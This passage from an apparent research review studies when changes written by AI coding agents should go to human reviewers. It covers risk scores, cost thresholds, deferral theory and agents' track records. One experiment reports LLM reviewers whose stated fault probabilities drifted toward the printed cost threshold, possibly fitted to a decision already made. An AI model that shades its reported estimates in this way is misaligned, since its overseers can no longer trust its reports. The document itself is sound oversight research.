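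| Share of incidents caught when flagging the riskiest | 5% of changes | 10% of changes | 50% of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| iDiffLlama-13B without fine-tuning on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B with fine-tuning on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The model also did better in another part of Meta, where the researchers had not trained it. When flagging 10% of changes, it caught 39.4% of incidents, compared with 26.3% for that organization's own regression model.

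Even so, almost every flagged change is harmless, because incidents are so rare. The riskiest tenth of the test set contains about 18,100 changes, of which about 129, or one in 140, caused incidents. The safest half contains about 90,500 changes and only 35 incidents, or one in 2,600. The score is therefore much better at finding changes that need little attention than at finding the ones that will fail. Meta uses it to hold back risky changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta also uses it to help select changes that can merge without human review.

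The raw score ranks changes by risk, but a team should not read it as a probability. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on a sample with one incident for every five harmless changes, although the real proportion was about one in 500. Scores from a model trained this way will be much too high as probabilities unless someone corrects them.

A deeper problem is that Meta's engineers review each other's changes, so the historical data show which changes caused incidents despite review. In the model Mockus and colleagues built for whole changes, the number of reviewers was one of the three most important features, along with earlier incidents and the number of files. Some types of change may have a good record because people read them carefully. If a team stops reviewing those changes because their scores are low, it removes part of what kept them safe.

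Meta has continued to develop the score and has counted 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing tests and reviewers. The version described in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) is a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Adams and colleagues mention catching 60% of incidents by flagging 10% of changes, but only as an example of what Meta optimizes the score for. Liu and colleagues still put the result at just over 40%.

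Their own contribution is to highlight the parts of a flagged change to which the model gave the most weight, because a reviewer cannot tell from a number alone where to look. In changes that had caused outages, the top two blocks contained 53.85% of the lines that experts held responsible, while making up 26.28% of the changed lines. That is about twice as good as picking lines at random, but a reviewer who read only the highlighted blocks would still miss nearly half of the responsible lines.

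Amazon's Prime Video faces a similar problem during live sports. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses no information about the author or past incidents, to protect developers' privacy and allow its use on new projects. They used incident reports to identify 149 changes that had caused failures, then added 2,831 harmless changes to match Prime Video's incident rate of about 5%.

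The model uses 28 features. Some describe the structure of the code, such as its length, how deeply its conditions are nested, and how many paths a program can take through it. Others count the lines and files that the change affects, classify its purpose, or record violations of coding style. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, uses these features to predict whether a change is harmful. It flagged 78.8% of the harmful changes, and 92.6% of its flags were correct.

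By these figures, the Amazon model catches 79% of harmful changes by flagging about 4% of all changes, while Meta's catches 26% by flagging 5%. But the Amazon test was probably much easier, because the harmful changes came from the 40 software packages with the most incident-causing changes, and the researchers kept only clear cases.

The Amazon study also split its data at random, whereas Meta tested on later changes. With a random split, a model could learn to recognize an accident-prone file by its length and structure, then be tested on the same file. Only 11.6% of a logistic regression's flags were correct, and such a wide gap between two standard methods is a reason for caution. The share of correct flags also depends on how common incidents are. At Meta's incident rate of 0.2%, only about a third of the Amazon model's flags would be correct, assuming its error rates stayed the same.

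The comparison of features is more useful than the overall score. Kurup and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful changes caught with the share of flags that were correct. The model scored 0.809 with only the features of code structure and 0.565 with only the counts of changed lines and files. Removing those counts from the full model barely changed its score, from 0.846 to 0.848. Complicated code therefore seems to be a better warning sign than a long edit. The random split weakens this finding too, because structural features are the ones that would help a model recognize a file.

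Prompting a general-purpose language model did not work well. Kurup and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six labeled examples and asked it to classify each change. It caught 77.9% of the harmful changes, but only 15.7% of the changes it flagged were harmful. Newer models may do better, since Sonnet 4.5 outperformed its predecessor and current models are stronger than either. But fine-tuning on incidents nearly doubled the share of harmful changes that Meta's model caught when 10% of all changes were flagged. Even a model that reads code well therefore seems to benefit from data on an organization's own failures.

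### Changes that take up reviewers' time

The third kind of model predicts how much work a pull request will create for a project's maintainers. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) used 33,707 agent-written pull requests from AIDev and classed the fifth with the most reviews and comments combined as high-effort. They built a model to identify these from information available when a pull request opens, such as the number of lines added, the kinds of files, the length of the description and whether it contains a plan.

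They measured success with the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen low-effort one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.96 when trained on earlier pull requests and tested on later ones, and 0.83 on projects absent from the training data. Size alone scored 0.93 in the first test but only 0.65 in the second. One likely reason for the drop is that a 300-line change is routine in some projects and exceptional in others, so a size limit that works in one project may not suit another. A language model that read the descriptions scored 0.52.

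Dao and colleagues calculate that the fifth of pull requests with the highest predicted review effort contains 69% of those that take a lot of effort to review. They suggest using these predictions to turn away large changes that arrive without a plan, before anyone spends time on them. That is sensible, but it is different from escalating changes to a human. When a change would take a lot of effort to review, having the agent split it up may be the easiest response. CRBugBench suggests that splitting changes up would also help the automated reviewer.

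Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried the harder task of predicting the number of comments and the hours until the merge. They used the same dataset but included pull requests by people, and their features also covered the project's popularity and the time of submission. Their models explained 20% of the variation in comments and 12% of the variation in time, with an average error of 24 hours. They attribute much of the rest to factors not visible in the pull request, such as whether a reviewer is available.

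These results are compatible with the high scores Dao and colleagues report, because identifying a group of high-effort changes is easier than predicting exactly how much effort each one will take. Together, the findings support using predicted effort to sort a review queue, but not to schedule reviewers' time.

Pansuriya and colleagues also predicted whether each pull request would be merged. F1, the usual measure, is misleading here because nearly 92% of the pull requests were merged. Their best model scored 0.958, but always predicting a merge scored 0.957. The model's AUC was only 0.676. The length of the title and description mattered most for predicting acceptance, while the size and spread of the edit mattered more for predicting effort.

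Both studies measure how much review people gave a change, which can differ greatly from how much it needed. In Dao and colleagues' data, 28.3% of the pull requests merged within a minute of opening, too soon for anyone to have read most of them carefully. The model learns to predict low review effort for changes like these, even where nobody checked them. Dao and colleagues also inspected high-effort pull requests that their model had missed, and found small, harmless-looking ones that stalled because the agent could not deal with subjective feedback.

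### Which features carry over

A few features appear in all three kinds of model, but they do not have the same weight in each.

| Feature | Missed faults | Incidents | Review effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | Larger edits hide more faults | Adds little at Amazon once the model knows the code's structure | Strongest signal, but unreliable across projects |
| Spread over files or kinds of content | Lowers detection | Number of files is important at Meta | Raises effort |
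| Structure and complexity of the code | Not tested | Strongest group at Amazon, also used at Meta | Not tested |
| Earlier incidents in the same code | Not tested | Strongest signal in Meta's early models | Not tested |
| Description of the change | Can mislead the reviewer | Meta's language model reads the title and test plan | Length helps, but the wording hardly does |

The size and spread of a change are the obvious features to start with, because anyone can measure them as soon as a pull request opens. They are good indicators of how much there is to read and how easily a reviewer could miss a fault, but much weaker indicators of harm. Size also hardly helped predict later fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?*.

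The best indicators of harm are features of the code around the edit, such as its past incidents, its complexity and whether an important service depends on it. Past incidents are a reason to escalate to a human because a fault that the automated reviewer misses in such code is more likely to hurt someone. Nobody has shown that past incidents make a fault harder for the reviewer to spot.

A model based on size would score the invoice-page edit and the billing edit almost the same. A policy that escalates large changes would let both through and send the thousand-place renaming to a person. To distinguish the two edits, the model needs a feature that records what the code is for, such as a label on the billing service, or what has gone wrong there before.

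## How do costs and probabilities set the point for escalation?

A risk score only ranks changes. To decide which ones a person should see, a team must also put a cost on each kind of mistake. The team can then calculate the threshold with simple arithmetic, though most of the difficulty is in finding good numbers.

### Merging or rejecting

Suppose first that a team can only merge a change or reject it. Let p be the probability that the change is faulty, given everything the team knows about it. Accepting a faulty change costs C_FA (for "false accept"), rejecting a sound one costs C_FR ("false reject"), and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of merging is then p × C_FA, and the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − p) × C_FR. Rejecting is at least as good when

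(1 − p) × C_FR ≤ p × C_FA, which rearranges to p ≥ C_FR ÷ (C_FA + C_FR).

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) applies this textbook rule to AI code review. If a bad merge and a wrongful rejection cost the same, the team should reject once the chance of a fault reaches 50%. If a bad merge costs ten times as much, the threshold falls to 1/11, or 9.1%, and at twenty times it falls to 4.8%. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the team can measure both in hours or both in money.

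Evidence about the change determines p, while costs determine the threshold, though people easily confuse the two. A team could therefore merge the edit to the invoice list and hold back the one to the billing formula, even if each had a 3% chance of being wrong.

### Asking a person

Human review is a third option. Let h be its cost, including the reviewer's time and the delay, and let r be the share of the faults missed by the automated reviewer that a person would catch. Let C be the cost of a merged fault, and let p now be the probability that a change is faulty even though the automated reviewer has cleared it. An unattended merge costs pC on average. Human review costs h and still lets through faults worth (1 − r)pC. It is therefore the cheaper option when

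h + (1 − r)pC < pC, which simplifies to p > h ÷ (rC).

This threshold rises when reviews cost more, and falls when faults cost more or reviewers are better at catching them. If reviewers have no chance of catching a fault (r = 0), no level of risk justifies asking one. A dangerous change that reviewers cannot judge needs a better test or a slower release.

The formula leaves out some costs that would raise the threshold, including the time it takes to repair faults found in review and the sound changes that reviewers sometimes reject. It also counts all faults equally, although r should be the share of harm that a reviewer prevents. People were relatively worse at catching severe faults in CRBugBench, so a simple count probably overstates r. The formula also omits the benefit of what reviewers learn about the code, which would lower the threshold.

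With all three options open, human review belongs in the middle of the range. Above a certain risk, it is cheaper to send the change back to the coding agent than to have anyone read it. Comparing the cost of rejection, (1 − p) × C_FR, with the cost of review gives the upper limit:

p = (C_FR − h) ÷ (C_FR + (1 − r)C).

### An illustrative calculation

Most of the numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The value of r comes from CRBugBench, where adding people to the best model raised the share of faults found from 71.9% to 82.1%. People therefore added 10.2 of the 28.1 percentage points that the model had missed, so r = 10.2 ÷ 28.1, or about 0.36. This value is only a placeholder because the benchmark fixed the human share at half.

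Suppose a review takes half an hour and a merged fault wastes 100 hours. The threshold for escalation is then 0.5 ÷ (0.36 × 100), or about 1.4%. Suppose also that the automated reviewer catches 71.9% of faulty changes and clears 80% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 changes from a coding agent, first with 5% of them faulty and then with 3%.

| | 5% faulty | 3% faulty |
|---|---|---|
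| Faulty changes | 50 | 30 |
| Faulty changes cleared by mistake | 14 | 8.4 |
| Sound changes cleared | 760 | 776 |
| Chance that a cleared change is faulty | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Hours needed to review every cleared change | 387 | 392 |
| Hours saved by the faults people find | 510 | 306 |
| Cheaper option | Escalate | Merge |

Whether to escalate depends on the agent's fault rate, and the break-even point is about 3.8%. A team could estimate that rate from the agent's track record. Every cleared change has the same p in this example, so the team would escalate either all of them or none. With a risk score for each change, it could escalate only the riskier ones.

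Even in the first case, reviewers would find about five faults in 774 changes, or one in every 150 they read. Staying attentive is hard when faults are that rare, and if lapses in attention pushed r below about 0.28, the reviews would cost more than they saved.

The automated reviewer's quality also matters. If it caught only half of the faulty changes, as it might on unfamiliar private code, a change from the better agent that passed review would have a 1.9% chance of being faulty, and the team should escalate it after all.

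The cost of a fault, C, varies the most. If the invoice-list error costs ten hours, the threshold is about 14%, so almost any such edit can merge without human review. If a wrong billing formula costs 1,000 hours, the threshold is 0.14%, and a person should read nearly every edit to it. An estimate of C that is ten times too low makes the threshold ten times too high, and probably few teams could estimate the cost of a rare failure to better than a factor of ten.

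In the 5% case, the automated reviewer also objects to 226 changes, of which only 36 are faulty, so the chance of a fault is 16%. If rejecting a sound change wastes ten hours, the upper limit for human review is 12.8%, which would mean sending all 226 back without asking anyone. That limit assumes the person is searching for an unknown fault. A person who has a specific objection to check will do better. If r is 0.9 for these changes, the upper limit rises to 47.5%, and a person should look at them.

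### When reviewers' hours run out

*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 software practitioners, treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource and notes that tools that make code easier to write don't necessarily make it easier to review. Once reviewers have no spare time, reviewing one change means leaving another unreviewed, so the cost h must include the lost benefit of the skipped review.

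Suppose 400 changes in a week exceed the 1.4% threshold, but the reviewers have only 100 hours, enough to review 200. If the other costs are equal across changes, they should review the 200 riskiest. If the least risky of these has a 3% chance of being faulty, reviewing it saves 0.03 × 0.36 × 100 hours, or 1.08 hours on average. The shortage therefore raises the effective h from half an hour to 1.08 hours, and the threshold from 1.4% to 3%.

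Economists call such a cost a shadow price. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a test of when language models should answer a question and when they should refuse. It proves that a shared budget for dealing with unnecessary refusals has the same effect as a fixed charge for each one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three aims for an automated system: to minimize total cost, to keep its error rate below a target, or to make as few errors as possible while handling a minimum share of cases. All three lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts a case if its expected loss is below a threshold.

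A manager who orders people to read the riskiest 10% of changes has therefore implicitly decided how much reviewer time is worth spending to avoid a fault. If the least risky of those changes has a 0.5% chance of a fault, reviewing it takes half an hour and saves about eleven minutes on average.

The point for escalation also depends on how many items are already waiting for review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study platforms that can send posts to human moderators. They show that fixed thresholds waste moderators' time because the number of posts and the number of available moderators both fluctuate. Their rule sends a post to a moderator only if the harm that review could avoid exceeds the delay to other posts, which is estimated from the number of posts of the same type already waiting. They prove that the rule comes close to the best achievable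 result when posts stay harmful for a long time.

A team could apply the same idea to escalation, raising the threshold when reviewers are busy and lowering it when they have time. But a harmful post can keep doing harm while it waits for review, whereas an unmerged code change only delays work. A queue of pull requests is therefore safer than a queue of posts, unless the team reacts to the delay by merging without review. For the riskiest code, letting the queue grow would be better than raising the threshold.

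### Three older theories

A system with a reject option can abstain from a decision and hand it over. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with deriving, in 1957, the best rule for when to abstain, both for a fixed cost per abstention and for a cap on how often the system may abstain. With a fixed cost, the system decides a case itself unless its expected loss from doing so is greater than the cost of abstaining.

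Chow's rule doesn't account for variation in how well the person decides, so for code review it corresponds to r = 1. The threshold is then h ÷ C, which is 0.5% in the worked example instead of 1.4%. A team that assumes its reviewers catch everything will therefore ask them to read too much.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates had significant errors. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for such errors. A case can be ambiguous given the information the model has, or it can be unlike anything in the training data. For example, a risk model trained on changes to web pages may confidently give a low risk score to the first payment system change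 it sees. A separate check for unfamiliar changes would be safer than merging on the score alone.

Selective prediction lets the user choose an acceptable error rate instead of setting costs. The system then handles as large a share of cases as it can within that limit, and this share is called its coverage. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) start with a trained classifier and a confidence score. They sort labeled cases by confidence and search for a cutoff above which a statistical upper bound on the error rate stays within the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their network mislabeled about 6.5% of images when it had to label them all. With a 1% target, it labeled 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

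The method needs cases with known answers, drawn independently from the same source as future cases. The score must also rank cases well, or coverage will be low. A team might require that no more than 1% of unattended merges be faulty. To establish this with the 99.9% certainty that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, it would have to check at least 688 merges, even if it found no faults. A lack of incidents so far is a weak substitute for such a check. The guarantee also lapses when a new version of the coding agent starts producing different faults.

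Learning to defer also accounts for the person's mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment. A reject option would send such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Their training method therefore counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it hands over. They prove that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

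In code review, r should therefore vary from change to change. Suppose two changes each have a 2% chance of a fault that would cause a 100-hour loss. One alters a discount rule that the reviewer knows well, so r is 0.36. The other alters the timing of parallel processes, where r is only 0.05. Reviewing the first saves 0.72 hours on average, more than the half hour it takes. Reviewing the second saves only 0.1 hours, yet a policy based on risk alone would treat the two changes the same.

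*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that, when all errors are equally bad, the system should defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. The rule can also include the cost of the expert's time. The paper gives a training objective that leads to this rule with enough data and a flexible enough model. Each training example must contain the case, the correct answer and the expert's decision. The expert may have information that the model lacks, as human code reviewers often do.

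In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) explain why companies find such methods hard to use. Earlier methods for teams required every expert's decision on every training case, and mostly ignored unequal error costs and limits on each person's workload. Their method needs only one expert's decision per case. It estimates how likely each expert is to be right, then assigns the whole batch of cases to minimize expected cost within everyone's limits. In tests on fraud alerts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. However, the nine fraud analysts were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how predictable real reviewers' mistakes are.

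| Approach | When a person gets the case | Data required | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option | The expected loss from deciding exceeds a fixed cost | Accurate probabilities and costs | The person's expected loss doesn't vary by case |
| Selective prediction | Confidence falls below a cutoff set for a target error rate | Cases with known answers and a confidence score | Future cases come from the same source |
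| Learning to defer | The person is expected to do better, after any charge for time | Cases with known answers and the person's decisions | The person's past errors predict future ones |

Learning to defer needs the data that would be hardest for a software company to collect, because many changes get no human review. A practical compromise is to use the formula h ÷ (rC) with a rough value of r for each broad type of change.

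### Asking a language model for the probability

All of these rules need a probability, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the automated reviewer. Kudum and colleagues tested whether the stated probability still describes the code when the prompt also includes the costs and a request for a decision.

The experiment used 360 reported issues from Python projects. Each issue was paired with two patches (proposed code changes) by the same coding agent, one that had passed the project's tests and one that had failed, so half of the 720 patches were faulty. The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex. They received the issue, the patch and the surrounding code, but could not run anything. They also received a warning or an all-clear from a monitor, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

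In the main comparison, each reviewer judged 400 patches twice, using two prompts that differed only in the costs and the matching threshold. One prompt gave equal costs and a threshold of 50%, while the other made accepting a faulty patch ten times as costly and gave a threshold of 9.1%. The reviewer's probability that a patch was faulty should have been the same under both prompts, but it moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer.

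Part of that movement was ordinary randomness. In a smaller test of 40 cases per reviewer, DeepSeek's answers moved by 15.4 points when the researchers repeated the same prompt and by 17.4 points when they changed the costs, a difference too small to interpret. For the other three reviewers, changing the costs moved the answers 3.8 to 6.8 points more than repeating the prompt did. The costs therefore affected those three, but much less than the headline figures imply. The randomness is also a problem in itself, because a probability that shifts by five or ten points between identical requests is of little use for deciding whether a case crosses a threshold of 9.1%, let alone 1.4%.

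Worryingly, in a separate set of matched cases, three of the four reviewers also reported lower risks on average when faulty patches became more costly to accept. Mistral gave the threshold as its estimate in 37 of the 80 cases where the monitor gave an all-clear, but never gave that number in the matching cases with equal costs. The experiment can't show whether the reviewers copied the number, drifted towards it, or chose a decision first and then produced a probability to fit. It also can't separate the effect of the costs from that of the printed threshold, because both changed together.

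To see how much this mattered, Kudum and colleagues added up the losses using the 10:1 cost ratio. Rejecting both patches for an issue loses 1, because one of them is sound. The table compares the reviewers' own decisions with those of a simple program that applied the 9.1% threshold to their stated probabilities.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decision | Program, with probabilities from the 10:1 prompt | Program, with probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
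|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Every reviewer did worse than a policy of rejecting everything. Using the probabilities that the reviewers had given under equal costs improved the results greatly, while applying the threshold by program helped only a little, so poor arithmetic was not the main problem. GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate probabilities of the four when nobody mentioned costs, but it made the worst decisions when the costs were 10:1. A team that chose its reviewer by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the worst one for this prompt.

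Other experiments suggest that language models respond poorly to stated costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that several leading models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty for errors was so extreme that they should have declined often. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models on factual questions. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but with that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

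However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict when each of four models would abstain. Models seem to have useful information about their own uncertainty but to weigh it poorly against costs. More capable models aren't necessarily better at this. In UtilityBench, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and GPT-5 61%. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower once the costs of errors and refusals were included, because it more often answered questions it should have refused.

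### Applying the costs in code

As a remedy, Kudum and colleagues propose keeping the costs out of the prompt. The reviewer estimates only the chance that the patch will fail. A program then corrects the estimate using past cases with known outcomes, combines it with the monitor's score and applies the threshold. If the costs change, the team changes one number in the program, and the estimates still mean the same thing.

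A program is also better than the model reviewers at combining evidence. Suppose a warning system is right about 80% of faulty patches and 80% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, a warning multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so a 20% risk becomes 50%. Kudum and colleagues gave the reviewers warnings of stated reliability and compared their revised estimates with this calculation. The calculation was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

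With equal costs, the full pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per issue, compared with 1 for rejecting every patch. On average, it lost 0.07 less than a similar program without the monitor. The monitor was more accurate than three of the reviewers, and adding their estimates to its own did not help. A second opinion is therefore worth testing on its own before a team pays for both opinions.

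At 10:1 costs, the pipeline avoided the reviewers' heavy losses only by accepting nothing, which a program with no reviewer could also have done. Its stated probabilities were too inaccurate to do better. Kudum and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and the best version of the pipeline scored 0.22.

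The mix of patches made acceptance especially hard. When half of all patches are faulty, the evidence must reduce the odds of a fault tenfold before the risk falls below 9.1%. If only 5% are faulty, the average patch is already below that threshold, and the same pipeline would probably accept most of them. The result therefore shows that these scores could not pick out safe patches from a batch with so many faulty ones, not that automated approval is impossible at 10:1 costs. Reviewers that can run code and explore the project may do better.

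Moving the threshold into a program doesn't make the probabilities accurate, and a correction that works on one set of cases can fail on another. Moon applied a threshold, outside the model, to small models' estimates of whether their answers were correct. When Moon fitted a correction to the estimates on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than letting the models abstain. A company should therefore check calibration on its own code.

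That takes a lot of data at the low risks where escalation decisions fall. To measure a fault rate of about 1.4% to within 0.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a team needs roughly 5,900 cleared changes and must know which were faulty. Anthropic merges more than that in a day. Bashi AI's three engineers would need about 90 weeks at their 2026 merge rate, and would probably replace both the coding agent and the automated reviewer before they finished.

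## How much does an agent's past record say about its next change?

In the worked example, human review of an agent's cleared changes was worthwhile when 5% of its changes were faulty but not when 3% were. A team can act on that difference only if it can tell an agent with a 5% fault rate from one with a 3% rate. That takes about 1,500 checked changes from each agent, by the usual statistical standards of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Production incidents are much rarer than faults, so comparing agents by their incidents takes a far longer record.

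### From clean merges to a probability

Suppose n of an agent's changes have merged without causing an incident. If the agent's incident rate is p and the changes are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The rate that makes this chance 5% is a 95% upper bound on p, because any higher rate would give the clean run less than a 5% chance. Except for short runs, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean merges the bound is about 1%, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

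Even if none of the 786 changes that Bashi AI merged in twelve weeks had caused an incident, the 95% upper bound on its incident rate would be 0.38%, nearly twice the rate in Meta's data. At the same pace, Bashi AI would take 46 weeks to merge 3,000 changes.

Passing such a test also depends partly on luck. An agent with a true incident rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 merges without an incident. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time.

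A team can update a Bayesian estimate after an incident without starting again. It expresses its initial belief about the incident rate as a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which works like a record of *a* incidents and *b* clean merges and has a mean of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Each new incident adds one to *a*, and each clean merge adds one to *b*. Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1%. After 200 clean merges it becomes Beta(1, 299), with a mean of 0.33%. If the next merge causes an incident, the mean roughly doubles, to 2 ÷ 301, or 0.66%. The range of plausible rates around the mean is also wide. Just before that incident, there was still a one-in-twenty chance that the true rate was above 1%.

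The result depends on how firmly the team held its initial belief. Beta(10, 990) also has a mean of 1%, but it carries as much weight as 1,000 merges. After the same 200 clean merges its mean is 0.83%, and the incident raises it only to 0.92%. The team can reasonably base both numbers on incident rates from other agents' changes to similar code.

*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a working score of this kind, but it rates the notes that agents share with each other rather than the agents themselves. Part of a note's score comes from agents' votes, and the calculation starts as if ten agents had already voted and split evenly. Three unanimous upvotes therefore raise the approval rate only from 50% to 61.5%. The starting weight for human votes is only three, so a single human upvote raises the rate from 50% to 62.5%.

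Teams can learn faster from more common events. Distinguishing a 6% revert rate from a 12% one takes about 350 merges from each agent, while distinguishing a 0.1% incident rate from a 0.2% one takes about 23,500. But reverts are a less precise measure of harm, since a team may revert a harmless change that it no longer wants.

### Whose record is it?

An agent's record could cover a model, such as Claude Opus 5, or a product that runs it, such as Claude Code. It could also cover one prompt template, or only a product's work in one repository or on one type of change. Researchers who use public data mostly have to study products because, as Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out, the data rarely show which model was used, and one product may run several.

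Companies can keep narrower records, as Meta does for each runbook, a prompt template for a particular kind of change. Adams and colleagues note that Meta may block one runbook because of past reverts while allowing another that makes identical changes. If both make the same changes to similar code, the difference between their records is probably luck, and combining the records would give a better estimate of how often such changes are reverted.

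A team can have strong evidence about its agents in general but almost none about any particular use, because dividing the record leaves few cases in each group. Suppose a team has 3,000 clean merges, divided evenly among three model versions, ten repositories and five types of change. Each of the 150 groups then has 20 merges, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%.

Broad records can mislead because they mix unlike cases. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, studied 71,677 pull requests from six agents. Those with a line crediting a co-author had a merge rate of 55.6%, compared with 77.5% for those without one. When Codex's pull requests were excluded, the gap reversed, and those with the line had a merge rate 23.7 percentage points higher, an example of Simpson's paradox. Codex accounted for almost half of the data and had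 a merge rate of 82.9%, but it added the line to only 1.2% of its pull requests, so the overall comparison was largely between Codex and the other agents.

Even comparisons within a single agent could mislead. The merge rate for Copilot's pull requests was 41.9 percentage points higher with the line than without it, but those without it were mostly drafts containing a single commit (one saved set of edits). When Yu and colleagues compared only Copilot pull requests with several commits, within the same repositories, the gap disappeared.

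Hierarchical pooling blends a narrow group's own incident rate with that of a wider group, giving the narrow group more weight as its cases accumulate. Suppose an agent's overall incident rate is 0.5%, and the team uses Beta(1, 199) as the prior for its billing changes, equivalent to one incident in 200 merges. If the agent has had one incident in 20 billing merges, the raw rate is 5%, but the pooled estimate is 2 ÷ 220, or 0.9%. With 20 incidents in 400 merges, the raw rate is still 5%, but the pooled estimate rises to 21 ÷ 600, or 3.5%. The weight of the wider record, 200 merges here, should be smaller the more the types of change differ. A full hierarchical model estimates this weight from the data.

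Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, pooled repositories in this way. They used closed pull requests by five agents in popular Python projects and fitted the model

log-odds of merging = baseline + agent effect + period effect + repository effect.

The repository effects come from a shared normal distribution, so the estimate for a project with only a few pull requests stays close to the average. In projects with at least two pull requests from the agent, the raw merge rate was 90.7% for Codex and 79.1% for Claude Code. For a typical repository, the model reverses the order, estimating 73.5% for Codex and 84.3% for Claude Code, but the difference is not statistically significant. A few busy projects that merge nearly everything probably raise Codex's raw rate a lot.

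Pooling helps only if the wider group is relevant. An agent's first change to payment code will look safe if the team pools it with the agent's thousand edits to web pages. The incident rate of other agents' payment changes would be a better starting point.

### Does knowing the agent help?

Selvanayagam asked this question in *Does the Agent Matter?*, a short abstract in the 2026 Student Research Competition at FSE, a software engineering conference. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb report that reviewer intervention and repository context affect merging more than the agent's identity alone.

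Yu and colleagues reached a similar result in much more detail. They first predicted whether each change would be merged from a few facts about it, including its size, the co-author line and the number of reviews, then added information in stages. The table gives the AUC at each stage, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information available to the model | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) |
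|---|---|---|
| Facts about the change | 0.678 | 0.774 |
| Plus the agent's name | 0.736 | 0.786 |
| Plus the number of earlier pull requests in the repository | 0.760 | 0.815 |
| Plus details of the workflow and task | 0.786 | 0.832 |

Adding the agent's name raises the stronger model's AUC by only 0.012. This probably understates the name's value, because the co-author line already helps the model distinguish Codex from Copilot without it. Still, once the model had all the other information, scrambling the agents' names lowered the AUC by only 0.008, compared with 0.071 for scrambling the repository's earlier activity.

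Many of these facts, such as the number of reviews, are not available when a pull request opens. A model limited to the agent's name, the type of task and the repository's earlier activity scored 0.741. When Yu and colleagues trained this model on pull requests from before 15 August 2025 and tested it on later ones, up to October, the score fell to 0.641. Part of the drop may come from counting still-open pull requests as unmerged, which affects recent ones most. But the drop also suggests that what a model learns about agents and projects goes out of date within months.

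A new agent has no record, so a team might judge it by the records of others. Yu and colleagues tested this by training their full model on five agents and applying it to the sixth, leaving out each agent in turn. The model scored between 0.660 and 0.801 on five of the agents, but only 0.422 on Codex, which is worse than guessing. Other agents' records can therefore help a team judge a new agent that resembles them, but the team may not know in advance whether it does.

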